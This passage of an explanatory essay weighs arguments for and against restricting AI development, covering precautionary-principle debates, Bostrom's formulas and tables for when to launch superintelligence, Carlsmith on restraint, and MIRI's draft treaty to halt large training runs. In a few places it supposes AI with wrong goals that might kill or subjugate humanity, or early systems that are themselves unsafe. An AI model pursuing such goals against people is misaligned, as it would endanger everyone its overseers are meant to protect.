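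Sunstein thought the most important habit was "system neglect", the failure to see how a change in one place affects everything else. The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner asked people to improve life in a computer-simulated region by choosing policies. Many, including highly educated professionals, caused disasters. They added cattle, which led to overgrazing, or drilled wells without anticipating the effects on energy and the environment. The few who succeeded tended to take small, reversible steps or to consider all the effects at once.

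These findings explain how someone could think the strong principle gives clear advice when it doesn't, but they don't show that any particular fear is mistaken. Sunstein thought that controls on greenhouse gases were justified, even though he suspected that some of their support came from probability neglect. Other habits lead people to take too little care, and he acknowledged that people tend to be unrealistically optimistic and that officials may neglect distant risks. Availability could lead people to overestimate the risk of deaths linked to chatbots, because such a death is easy to remember, and to underestimate the risk of human extinction, because nobody has witnessed one.

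### What the defenders say

*Five charges against the precautionary principle* (Sandin, Peterson and colleagues, 2002) defends the principle against complaints that it is ill-defined, absolutist, unscientific, a mere value judgement and a source of new risks. Much of the defence is that rival rules have the same faults. For instance, waiting for full scientific proof is also a value judgement. Sandin and colleagues concede that the principle is often vague, and ask its supporters to specify which threats it covers, how much evidence triggers it, what action follows and whether that action is compulsory.

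To answer the charge of absolutism, they imagined a food colouring that causes cancer in one person in ten billion billion over a lifetime. They argued that a precautionary regulator need not ban it, because the principle can include a threshold below which regulators ignore a risk. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the principle forbids everything with a conceivable danger, but not to Sunstein, whose version of the strong principle, published a year later, includes a threshold of plausibility. The philosopher Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014), pointed out that the contradiction returns whenever the precaution's own side effects pass the threshold.

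Sandin and colleagues argued that precautions create new risks when regulators look at a problem too narrowly. A regulator who considers only what pesticides do to the environment will overlook the famine that could follow if crops fail without them, whatever decision rule she uses. They proposed applying the precautionary principle to precautions as well. That would make regulators look for side effects, but if using pesticides and not using them could both cause serious harm, the principle would forbid both. Peterson, one of the five co-authors, later changed his mind and argued in *The precautionary principle should not be used as a basis for decision-making* against relying on the principle to choose between options.

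Others appeal to the common view that harming people is worse than failing to help them. On this view, a company's duty not to poison anyone may outweigh society's interest in its products. Steel thought this reply backfires, because regulating is also a government action. Any harm the regulation causes would fall under the government's stricter duty not to harm people, while protecting them from pollution would fall under its weaker duty to help.

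In *A core precautionary principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner limited the principle to cases where it works. He started from *maximin*, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. As a general rule, maximin is too cautious. Suppose one option yields either 7 or 6 and another yields either 15 or 5. Someone following maximin would choose the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. Gardiner therefore applied the rule only when four conditions hold, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists: nobody has reliable probabilities, the decision-makers care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, the other options could have unacceptable outcomes, and the threats are realistic. His everyday example is buying insurance.

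This does avoid the paralysis. If the precaution could also lead to an unacceptable outcome, the rule's conditions don't hold, so it gives no instruction rather than two contradictory ones. But the rule may apply only to easy cases. On Steel's reading, the precaution must be certain to prevent the catastrophe and have very small downsides, and most decision rules would recommend such a precaution anyway.

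On a more generous reading, the rule could support demanding precautions because some outcomes are so terrible that no gain could make up for them. But it would still require people to care little about what they give up, which patients waiting for a cure that AI might help to find would not accept. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) rejects Gardiner's whole approach, arguing that a set of practices from navigation captures our intuitions about caution better than his single rule.

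Steel's own version has the best chance of covering hard cases. Under it, regulators must avoid decision rules that let scientific uncertainty cause endless delay. They then decide, for the case at hand, how much evidence is enough, how bad the harm must be, and what precaution should follow. The precaution must be proportional, which Steel defines by two tests. *Consistency* means that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also forbid it. *Efficiency* means preferring the less costly of the precautions that pass the consistency test.

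The invented ban on medical chatbots prevents 80 deaths a year from wrong advice and causes 50 through its side effects. The version "stop anything that may cause deaths" both supports and forbids the ban, so it fails the consistency test. The version "stop anything that may cause more than 60 deaths a year" supports the ban without forbidding it. A regulator could get the same result with any threshold from 50 up to just below 80, but only because the ban causes fewer deaths than it prevents. When the evidence on both sides is equally good, the consistency test amounts to comparing the two harms.

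When the evidence for one harm is stronger than the evidence for the other, the test often can't determine which policy to choose. Suppose a pause in AI development would almost certainly cause 1,000 deaths by delaying a medicine, while continuing carries a speculative risk of human extinction. "Prevent whatever might plausibly cause extinction" supports the pause, while "Prevent whatever will almost certainly kill 1,000 people" forbids it. Each version is consistent, so the regulator must decide whether the better evidence on one side matters more than the greater harm on the other. And if the pause might let an authoritarian power gain permanent control, as Amodei fears, a version that covers every possible existential catastrophe would forbid both the pause and continued development.

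Steel's principle therefore avoids paralysis by requiring a comparison of risks. Unlike an expected-value calculation, the comparison doesn't need exact probabilities, and it doesn't have to treat good and bad outcomes alike. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) defends views on which worst cases get extra weight but other outcomes still count, and Sunstein (2005), in *Laws of Fear*, accepted a narrow "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for the most serious risks. Under all of these positions, a regulator must still compare the risks when both choices are dangerous.

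### Precaution against innovation

Opponents of AI regulation have their own "innovation principle". A European industry group has promoted it since 2013, and under it EU institutions should fully assess how any proposed rule would affect innovation. On a modest reading, this only requires officials to count forgone benefits. In 2019 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, argued for a stronger version, in which speculative worries should not hold back AI's concrete benefits. Kaivanto observes that this version is the mirror image of the most extreme precaution. It gives no weight to a speculative harm that the strong precautionary principle would treat as decisive.

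Kaivanto argues that the weak versions of the two principles are compatible, because both require regulators to count the cost of each possible mistake: blocking a harmless product or allowing a harmful one. His model borrows from signal detection theory, a branch of statistics about making decisions from unreliable evidence. In simplified form, the regulator should block a product when the evidence is more than K times as likely to come from a harmful product as from a harmless one, where:

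K = (probability it is harmless ÷ probability it is harmful) × (extra cost of wrongly blocking ÷ extra cost of wrongly allowing)

Suppose, using invented figures, that a new AI product has a 10 per cent chance of being harmful. Blocking a harmless product would lose 2 units of benefit, and allowing a harmful one would do 100 units of damage. K is 9 × 2/100, or 0.18. The regulator should block the product even if a harmful product is only a fifth as likely as a harmless one to produce the evidence, because that ratio, 0.2, is still above K.

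If a countervailing risk also does 8 units of harm whenever the regulator blocks the product, wrongly blocking it does 10 units of harm instead of 2. Wrongly allowing it does only 92 units more harm than rightly blocking it, because blocking would have done 8 units anyway. K rises to 9 × 10/92, or 0.98, so to justify blocking the product, the regulator now needs evidence that points about as strongly to harm as to safety.

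If K is close enough to zero, almost no evidence could change the decision, and Kaivanto's model gives a red light. A very large K gives a green light. In between, the regulator should wait and monitor. But when science cannot distinguish harmful products from harmless ones, the middle range disappears, and the regulator should block the product if K is below 1 and allow it if K is above 1. In the example, increasing the countervailing risk from 8 units to 9 raises K to 1.09 and reverses the decision. Two groups that disagree slightly about K can then want opposite policies. Kaivanto uses this to explain why some people would shut down AI innovation and others would remove every restriction on it.

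The model is most useful for products with a known purpose. Britain's medicines regulator has a "sandbox" in which companies test AI medical devices on a limited scale under supervision, so both sides can learn how much harm mistakes would cause. Kaivanto doubts that this can work for foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind today's chatbots, because nobody can list all their uses or, therefore, estimate the harm from mistakes. He also admits that opposing groups will dispute the estimates. His reconciliation of the two principles is therefore weakest for foundation models, which are the systems that proposed bans and waits would mainly affect.

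### Which arguments for restricting AI depend on the strong principle

Many arguments for restricting AI need only the weak precautionary principle. Kaivanto describes calls, beginning in 2018, to take precautions without waiting for full scientific certainty, because by then it may be too late to prevent the harm. These calls are close to the Rio position, and Sunstein's objection doesn't apply to them.

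Several restrictions already reflect a comparison of risks. New York's school moratorium exempts the pupils who would lose most from it, and the city will review its effects after a year. Anthropic limited the release of Mythos but gave it to organisations that could use it to repair software. Amodei supports a wait of 60 to 90 days but opposes a general halt, because he sees serious dangers in both haste and restraint. Any of these judgements may be wrong, but showing that a restriction has side effects is not enough to refute them, because the people who made them had already considered some side effects.

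The American chip rule is more like Wingspread. It makes some buyers in Brazil or Malaysia get a licence before they have done anything wrong, which puts much of the burden on them. Qualifying American-owned buyers are exempt, so the burden falls on fewer buyers.

The bill to ban superintelligence is stricter than Wingspread in one respect, because its ban is permanent, whereas Wingspread would let a developer who met the burden of proof go ahead. People can support the bill with or without the strong principle. One supporter might rely on the principle and say that the government must forbid superintelligence because nobody has proved it safe. An opponent can answer that nobody has proved the ban safe either, and Sunstein's argument shows why the strong principle cannot settle the dispute. Another supporter might compare the risks and say that superintelligence is more likely to cause a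 catastrophe than a ban is, in which case an opponent has to challenge the estimates. The sponsors' plan for international agreements and export controls strengthens this second argument because it addresses displacement, one of the ban's main side effects.

The same applies to arguments against restriction. "An authoritarian state might build it first, so we must not slow down" is strong precaution in favour of building AI if the possibility alone is supposed to settle the question. Comparing the risks requires asking how much a given delay would raise that danger and how much it would lower others.

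Even if regulators reject the strong principle, they also have a good reason to put some of the burden of proof on AI developers. Sunstein reports that Wiener thought shifting the burden risked overregulation, but supported it because the people who propose an activity are best placed to produce information about it. A developer can test its own model more easily than an outsider can, but it is less well placed to say who would go without treatment, or which rival would catch up, if the model were never released. Regulators would need to get that evidence from someone else.

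## The view that delay costs more lives than it saves

About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from ageing and disease. If advanced AI could prevent most of these deaths, a restriction that delayed it would lead to many deaths, and would have to lower other risks a great deal to make up for them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) calculated how long a delay could be justified despite these deaths. Bostrom, a philosopher, has long warned that AI might cause human extinction, and he still thinks it might. But he concludes that for people alive today, building superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) fairly soon may be better than waiting, despite the risk.

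Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation on a patient with severe heart disease. She may die on the operating table, but without surgery she probably has only months to live. If she waits, a better surgeon may become available, but she could die first. Bostrom prefers this example to some writers' comparison with Russian roulette, in which anyone who refuses to play is safe. People who never build superintelligence will still die of old age, and they will still face wars and engineered diseases that it might have helped to prevent.

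His calculations use the person-affecting view, so they leave out everyone who would exist only if humanity survives. He also says that the calculations do not, on their own, support any particular policy.

### The launch-or-never threshold

The simplest choice is between launching superintelligence today and never launching it. People alive now have about 40 years left on average, which Bostrom gets by subtracting the world's median age from its life expectancy and rounding. He assumes that a successful launch would lead to medicine that keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent. At that rate, people would live about 1,400 more years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007).

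Let x be the chance that the launch kills everyone immediately. Launching raises average remaining life if:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

Dividing both sides by 1,400 gives 1 − x > 0.029, so x must be below about 97 per cent.

The threshold is this high because the assumed gain is so large. If superintelligence brought better medicine but no cure for ageing, and remaining life rose only from 40 years to 60, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, or x below 33 per cent. By this test, a one-in-four chance of human extinction would still be justified. If life after the launch were also twice as good, so that each year counted double, the threshold would rise to 67 per cent.

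### When waiting stops paying

Developers can also launch later, after safety research has lowered the risk. To find the best launch date, Bostrom uses a yearly death rate of m0 before the launch and m1 after it. The chance p that a launch would kill everyone starts at p0 and falls at a rate k, so after t years it is p0e^(−kt).

Suppose the annual risk of death is 1/40 before launch (m0) and 1/1,400 after it (m1), research cuts the risk of catastrophe by about a tenth each year (k = 0.1), and a launch today would have a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone. A year of research lowers that chance by about 5 percentage points, which adds 0.05 × 1,400 = 70 years to each person's expected life. But each person also has a 2.5 per cent chance of dying during that year and missing the 700 expected years that a launch today offers, an expected loss of 17.5 years. Those who wait also get one more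 year of ordinary life, so waiting is clearly better.

Once the risk is down to 10 per cent, another year of research adds only about 14 years of expected life, while the chance of dying first costs 31.5. It would have been better to launch sooner. The best moment is when the gains and losses from waiting are equal:

kp/m1 + 1 = m0(1 − p)/m1

Multiplying by m1 and rearranging gives the level of risk at which waiting stops paying:

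p* = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + k)

Bostrom's appendix reaches the same result from a formula for the expected years of life if the launch happens at time t:

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0t))/m0 + e^(−m0t) × (1 − p0e^(−kt))/m1

The first part is the years people can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until then, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times the long life that follows. E(t) is highest where its slope is zero, which gives:

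t* = (1/k) × ln[p0(m0 + k)/(m0 − m1)]

This is the time the risk takes to fall from p0 to p*. In the example, p* is 0.0243/0.125, or about 19 per cent, and the risk takes about 9.5 years to fall from 50 per cent to that level. Bostrom gets 9.4 years because he assumes the risk falls by exactly 10 per cent each year, which makes k about 0.105.

The forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists the best waits for many combinations of starting risk and safety progress, including these:

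| Yearly fall in risk | 5% starting risk | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

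(The published table has 14.3 years where this one has 31.4, an error that a reader found by rerunning the model.)

Very fast and very slow safety research both favour an early launch. Fast research is soon complete, and slow research reduces the risk too little to justify waiting. The wait is longest when the starting risk is high and falls slowly but steadily.

Anyone who repeated the calculation a year later would get a shorter remaining wait, because the risk would be lower by then. One commenter had worried that they would get the same wait again, and so would never launch.

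### Which death rate to use

The timing model makes waiting look deadlier than it is. Its annual death rate of 1/40, or 2.5 per cent, would mean about 560,000 deaths a day among 8.2 billion people. The true number is 170,000, a figure Bostrom himself cites. That is about 62 million deaths a year, or 0.76 per cent of the population.

The two rates differ because the model gives everyone the same risk of death at every age, but most people alive today are young enough that their risk will stay low for decades. An average of 40 remaining years is the right figure for choosing between launching now and never launching, but the harm of a short delay depends on how many people die during it.

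If 0.0076 replaces 1/40 and nothing else changes, p*, the risk at which to launch, is 0.0069/0.1076, or about 6 per cent instead of 19. Starting from a 50 per cent risk, the best wait is about 20.5 years, more than twice as long as before. Waiting is still better at 19 per cent, when Bostrom's version would launch, because another year of research would lower the chance of extinction by about 1.9 percentage points. That would save an expected 156 million of the people now alive, while about 62 million people would die in that year.

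This correction goes somewhat too far, because people alive today will grow older during the wait and die at a higher rate. The formula should use their death rate at launch. If that rate had risen to 1.2 per cent after 16 years, for example, p* would be about 10 per cent, and the risk would reach that level in the same year. The best stopping point therefore lies between 6 and 19 per cent, if Bostrom's other assumptions hold. That supports a much longer delay than he suggests, but not a permanent ban.

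### Discounting, risk aversion and late safety research

Many people care less about a benefit the later it comes. Bostrom represents this with a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, on top of the chance of dying before the benefit arrives. At that rate, the 1,400-year life that would follow a successful launch is worth about 33 years of life today, and an ordinary 40-year life is worth about 18. The longer life is then less than twice as valuable as the ordinary one, instead of 35 times. As a result, the highest risk of catastrophe at which launching is better than never launching falls from 97 per cent to about 44 per cent.

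Discounting has less effect on the best wait when safety research is making good progress. With a starting risk of 50 per cent that falls by 10 per cent a year, discounting increases the best wait from 9.4 years to 11.3. But if the risk falls by only 1 per cent a year, discounting changes the best choice from an immediate launch to a 29-year wait.

If life after the launch would also be much better, impatience becomes a reason to hurry, since waiting postpones the better life. Risk aversion works the other way. Few people would accept a coin flip that would either double their remaining years or kill them on the spot, even with a small bonus for winning. Bostrom models this by making each extra year of life worth a little less than the one before, using estimates from health economics. For a 50 per cent starting risk that falls by 10 per cent a year, the results are:

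| Assumptions | Best wait | Risk of extinction at launch |
|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 3% discount rate | 11.3 years | 15% |
| 3% discount rate, life after launch twice as good | 6.7 years | 25% |
| The same, with risk aversion | 8.4 years | 21% |

All these figures assume steady safety progress, but Bostrom expects progress to speed up once developers have a system they could launch, because they can then run it under controlled conditions and use it to help with safety research. In his examples, the risk falls by 70 per cent a year for the first 0.3 years and 25 per cent a year for the next year, which roughly halves it. It then falls by 5 or 10 per cent a year for five years, and by 2 per cent a year after that.

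If such a system existed today and had a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone, the best wait would be 1.3 years with 5 per cent progress in the third stage, and 4.1 years with 10 per cent. Launching after 1.3 years in the first case would still carry a risk of about 26 per cent. Nobody has measured how fast safety research lowers the chance of extinction, so the model cannot be used to decide whether a pause should last one year or four.

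Bostrom advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly towards a system that could be launched, then being ready to pause before releasing it widely. In some of his examples, the best plan is to speed up development by more than a decade to reach the productive period of safety research sooner. He is therefore more sympathetic to a short, late pause than to an early slowdown, although he lists many ways any pause could go wrong. He also points out that measures with other purposes, such as chip export controls, probably slow AI too, so a full evaluation should include the effects of that delay.

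### Who gains from an early launch

The best date differs from person to person. For someone with a 5 per cent chance of dying in the next year, perhaps because she is old or ill, the formula gives a stopping risk of about 33 per cent when k is 0.1. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that Bostrom assumes for everyone after the launch. In the basic model, she loses nothing by waiting another year, so she should favour waiting for as long as she stays that healthy and the risk keeps falling.

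People with hard lives also have less to lose and more to gain. Bostrom observes that a policy that gives extra weight to the worst-off, as many welfare economists recommend, would therefore favour an earlier launch. One might reply that the old have already had their share of life, and that years beyond about 70 matter less. The young would then count for more, and the best wait would be significantly longer.

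He rejects this view because much of what makes old age unattractive, such as illness and loneliness, might disappear after a successful launch. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health. People who value extra years this highly in hospital would presumably value healthy years at least as much.

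### Why longer life matters more than wealth

Superintelligence might also make people much richer, but this justifies less risk than one might expect. As Bostrom summarises it, the economist Charles Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) considers a planner who chooses how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but has a constant yearly chance of causing extinction. The best choice depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

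A simplified calculation with illustrative figures shows why. Suppose the AI raises everyone's consumption by 10 per cent a year and has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone. At the start, people value a year of life at six times what they consume in a year. Running the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as people value 10 per cent more consumption above avoiding a 1 per cent chance of losing everything. It stops being worthwhile once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

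If each doubling of consumption improves people's lives by the same amount, the planner should run the AI for 40 years. Consumption would rise about 55-fold, and the total chance of extinction would be 33 per cent. If each doubling improves life only half as much as the one before, people who are already comfortable have little reason to risk their lives for more money. The planner should then stop after about 4.5 years, when consumption is 57 per cent higher and the total risk is about 4 per cent.

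Jones found that the planner should accept much more total risk if the AI also lowers death rates. People would then be risking years of life to gain more years, and extra years need not lose their value as quickly as extra income does. The case for haste therefore depends much more on medicine than on economic growth. According to Bostrom, Houlden (2024) extended Jones's model to include growth from sources other than AI and safety progress during a pause. Both additions strengthen the case for pausing the AI, because people would still get richer during the pause and could restart the AI at a lower risk.

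### Objections to the 97 per cent threshold

Bostrom notes that x can also stand for the expected share of humanity that the launch would kill. A commenter on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* concluded that the launch-or-never model therefore makes no distinction between a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies and a plan that certainly kills 97 per cent of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the plan horrifying, but anyone who cares at all about future generations should think the gamble even worse, because the plan would leave survivors who could have children.

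Bostrom replied that the threshold is only the level of risk below which a launch would raise life expectancy, and that he never meant to call a 97 per cent risk acceptable. The simple model leaves out considerations such as fairness and risk aversion. He added that there may be moral reasons to treat killing people differently from allowing a technology to develop, even if the expected number of deaths is the same.

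This is a good defence of the simplest model, but the objection also applies to the later models. In the table of waiting times for a starting risk of 50 per cent, every launch still has at least a 15 per cent chance of killing everyone. Most people would also be horrified by a plan that was certain to kill 15 per cent of humanity to extend the lives of the rest.

Another commenter complained that the model leaves out outcomes worse than death, such as a few powerful people using AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Including such outcomes would make the launch less attractive. But Bostrom points out that an AI with the wrong goals might not kill everyone. His threshold applies to the chance of extinction, so the tolerable chance of building such an AI could be higher than that threshold.

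### Objections to the assumed cure for ageing

Superintelligence might be safe and still fail to cure ageing. Suppose a successful launch had only a 10 per cent chance of extending remaining life to 1,400 years, and otherwise left it at 40. Average remaining life after a successful launch would be 0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 40 = 176 years, and the launch-or-never threshold would be 77 per cent. Even with a 1 per cent chance of a cure, the threshold would be 25 per cent.

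These thresholds stay high because the calculation counts centuries of life that few people have thought about at full value. With a 3 per cent discount rate and a 10 per cent chance of a cure, the threshold is only about 7 per cent. So someone who doubts the cure and cares less about the distant future has little reason to accept a large risk of extinction.

Some readers called the figure of 1,400 years arbitrary. Bostrom agreed that he had chosen it somewhat arbitrarily, to illustrate how life expectancy could rise despite a high risk. The figure has little effect on the timing rule. With an m0 of 1/40 and a k of 0.1, even an infinitely long life would raise the stopping risk only from about 19 per cent to 20 per cent, though a gain of only 20 years would lower it to about 7 per cent.

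The calculations also assume that everyone gets the treatment. One commenter imagined that only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires got it. Average remaining life would then rise by about four hours, and a launch would be worthwhile only if the chance of extinction were below about one in 80,000. This case is extreme, but it shows that the argument depends on who receives the medicine as well as on whether AI can invent it. Bostrom discusses how the best launch date differs between rich and poor, but sets aside most other questions about who would benefit.

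A critic on the forum objected that the paper never estimates how likely ordinary medical research is to extend lives in the next few decades, and treats the possibility only as a side case. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify a longer wait, but said progress had been slow so far. He thought less powerful AI might speed it up, which would be another reason to pause late rather than early.

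His paper gives the example of people becoming confident that medicine would cut the rate of age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years. Waiting 50 years for superintelligence would then lead to about as many deaths as waiting less than ten years would now. A restriction that delayed superintelligence but spared medical AI could therefore reduce the main harm of the delay.

Bostrom thinks early medical benefits from such AI would be limited because new treatments need long clinical trials and take time to reach the whole world. Treatments invented by a superintelligence might face similar delays, yet his model lowers the death rate at launch. A lag would make the launch somewhat less valuable, but it would barely change the harm from waiting, because launching a year later would still delay the treatments by a year.

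### Consent and future people

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objected that Bostrom pays almost no attention in his calculation to what people want. He expects that most people would not accept even a 1 per cent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. He also argued that nobody should impose such a risk on people without their informed consent. Requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, so he proposed requiring the support of a solid majority of the world's population.

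Bostrom replied to a similar complaint on the forum by distinguishing between analysing a choice and deciding who should make it. A surgeon, for example, can explain the odds and leave the decision to the patient. This distinction answers the charge that his calculation takes the decision away from people, but it does not show that they would accept the risk. If most people would refuse the risk he describes, even for a longer life, that is a reason to wait, even on a view that counts only people alive today.

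Many of those people also care about what happens after they die. Bostrom considers people's concern for their children, which favours waiting, and suggests that concern for elderly parents may roughly cancel it. Häggström replied that this leaves out concern for generations not yet born. He was also angry that Bostrom had published the person-affecting analysis first and left the impersonal one for later. He called the paper's statement of its limits a "deniability clause" and feared that policymakers would treat the results as advice.

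Bostrom told his forum critics that he considers the person-affecting view only one part of a more complicated morality, and that he thinks it useful to study each part separately. He also argued that governments act more as if they wanted to benefit their current citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. A critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if humanity dies out.

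Even a modest concern for future people lengthens the wait before launch. One commenter reran the basic model for people willing to give up 10 per cent of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a 20 per cent starting risk that falls by 10 per cent a year, the wait increased from 8 months to 11 years, which would cut the risk of extinction at launch from about 19 per cent to about 6 per cent. Every wait in the table grew by at least four years, so none of the cases still had an immediate launch.

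For someone who gives future people full weight, the main danger of waiting is that something else destroys humanity first. Bostrom describes a model in which Binder (2021) weighs the risk from superintelligence against this background risk. In the timing formula, m0 then becomes the yearly chance of extinction from causes other than AI. If m0 is 0.1 per cent, k is 0.1, and a successful launch would reduce the background risk to zero, the stopping risk is 0.001/0.101, or about 1 per cent. Reaching it from 50 per cent would take about 39 years. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, on the impersonal view, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely.

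## The view that restraint is worth its costs

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) made the impersonal case for very long delays more than two decades before he modelled the best launch date for people alive today. Many people who now want to restrict AI rely on less sweeping arguments. Some of them admit that restriction would delay benefits and create its own dangers, but think the lower risk of catastrophe is worth it.

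### One percentage point against ten million years

The 2003 paper begins with an argument that seems to make speeding up technology the most valuable thing anyone could do. The Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, has roughly 10^13 stars. If advanced technology could support ten billion people around each star, every second of delay in settling the supercluster would lose more than ten trillion potential lives.

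Bostrom rejected this conclusion because a catastrophe would lose the whole of that future, while a delay loses only a small part of it. Suppose the settled galaxies would last T years, and each of those years would have value v. A delay of d years loses d × v. Raising the chance of ever reaching that future by Δ gains Δ × T × v. The two are equal when:

d = Δ × T

If T is a billion years and Δ is one percentage point, d is 10 million years. Bostrom wrote "over 10 million years" because galaxies last for billions of years. The value v cancels out, so the number of stars and people doesn't affect this comparison.

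The result depends on how long the future lasts and whether distant years count in full. With a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, an endless future is worth only about 100 times its first year, so cutting the risk by one percentage point would justify about one year of delay. Bostrom noted that some discounting would not change his conclusion, but the rate has to be tiny. At 0.001 per cent a year, the same cut in risk would still justify a delay of about 1,000 years.

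The argument also assumes that value adds up, so that a billion years of good lives is a billion times better than one year of them. Someone who wants humanity to survive but doesn't much care how many people ever live can't use this calculation.

Finally, the percentage point is a reduction in existential risk from all causes. Suppose a ten-year ban lowered the risk from AI by one point, but in each of those years humanity had a 0.1 per cent chance of destroying itself in some way that safe AI would have prevented. The ban would then barely reduce total existential risk. So the argument shows that, on the impersonal view, a delay's effect on total existential risk matters far more than the benefits it forgoes, but it doesn't show that any particular delay lowers that risk.

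In the same paper, Bostrom wrote that utilitarians who take the person-affecting view must also consider the people who would die of old age before the benefits arrived. He quantified this consideration in his 2026 models. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, has some sympathy for counting future people but now considers it "an impractical detour". He argues that if AI might kill everyone by 2030, there is no need to debate about people a million years from now.

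### How many years a wait is worth

Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* makes a similar comparison over years and decades. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, says restraint "isn't costless" because it postpones any benefits that only advanced AI could bring. About 0.75 per cent of people die each year, and he assumes a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. Even if safe superintelligence would eliminate both those deaths and that risk, another year of delay is worthwhile for people alive today if it lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe by about 0.75 percentage points. A reduction of about 0.1 points is enough if the aim is humanity's long-term survival.

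Suppose that launching superintelligence today would have a 20 per cent chance of destroying humanity, and that each year of research removes a tenth of the remaining risk. The first year of research lowers the risk by 2 points, which is enough to justify waiting both for someone who counts only people alive today and for someone concerned with humanity's long-term survival. The gains then shrink. After ten years the risk is about 7 per cent and another year would remove only 0.7 points, so the first person should stop waiting. The second should wait 29 years, until the risk is just under 1 per cent. Their best launch dates are 19 years apart even though they agree on every fact.

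Carlsmith thinks it would be easy to make progress at the required rate for at least a few years, though maybe not for decades. He also criticises supporters of restraint who would stop AI over a risk of 1 per cent or less, or demand something like a formal proof of safety, without asking how quickly further waiting lowers the risk. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* likewise found that a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity.

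### A treaty against premature superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a detailed draft treaty. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has long warned of human extinction from AI. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans any training run of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and monitors those above 10^22. The upper limit is low enough to rule out training a model like DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025 that took about four times as many operations. People could keep using existing models, but governments would have to find every cluster of more than 16 H100s, a common type of AI chip, and move it to a monitored site. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.

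The draft also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer. Its authors concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they think limits on chips would fail without it. Better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. To keep covering equally capable systems, a limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year and a fifth of a chip after four. An H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most home computers, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), so by then the limit would cover them too. The authors doubt that governments could monitor people's home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

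They also list other costs of the agreement: the loss of beneficial AI, the end of the American lead, losses to industry, the risk of leaking secrets to inspectors, and new powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. To preserve some of AI's benefits, the agreement would allow narrow uses such as medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and self-driving cars. Carlsmith suspects that narrow systems would provide fewer of the benefits of general ones than some advocates hope.

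That list omits war, although the draft permits cyber or military attacks, as a last resort, on sites where someone is developing superintelligence. MIRI replies that frightened governments might attack anyway, and that the agreement gives them peaceful alternatives. If MIRI is right, the agreement could make war less likely overall. But if governments would otherwise not have attacked each other's data centres, the agreement would give them a reason to fight.

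Scher and colleagues accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially compared with the present race. They still prefer an agreement that could last for decades, because nobody knows how long it will take to make superintelligence safe and governments could end a long halt early. Their argument relies on *option value*, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

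Ending the halt early might be harder than this suggests. The United States and China would both have to consent to fundamental changes, so either could keep the halt in place after the other thought it safe to resume. A country could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but the coalition could use that time to make sure the departing country couldn't build superintelligence.

Carlsmith doubts that governments could keep up a halt for decades, largely because research on algorithms is hard to detect. He would use a pause of a few years to study real AI systems, with AI doing much of the work. Scher and colleagues think relying on AI for this work would be an irresponsible gamble, since early systems may be unable to solve the problem or may themselves be unsafe. Supporters of restraint therefore disagree about both the purpose of a pause and its length.

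Another complaint, in an online discussion of the proposal titled *New report*, was that the treaty has no exit plan. The draft does include suggested conditions for lifting the halt, such as a years-long record of solving safety problems and a consensus that the methods work, but it leaves the details open, so governments could disagree about whether the conditions had been met. In the July 2026 version, Scher and colleagues still say that the plan would probably work if governments adopted it today, that advances in AI could weaken it, and that the political will does not yet exist.

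Even governments that wanted a treaty might fear that a rival would cheat. Carlsmith gives an example in which both could still prefer to comply. In it, the chance of extinction is 50 per cent if a country builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if its rival does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. A country whose rival is rushing should probably rush too. But if the rival waits, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction.

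Whether victory is worth that much depends on how bad it would be to live under the rival. Let extinction be worth 0, a world led by one's own country 1, and a world led by the rival b. If waiting leads to a world halfway between the last two, it is the better choice when:
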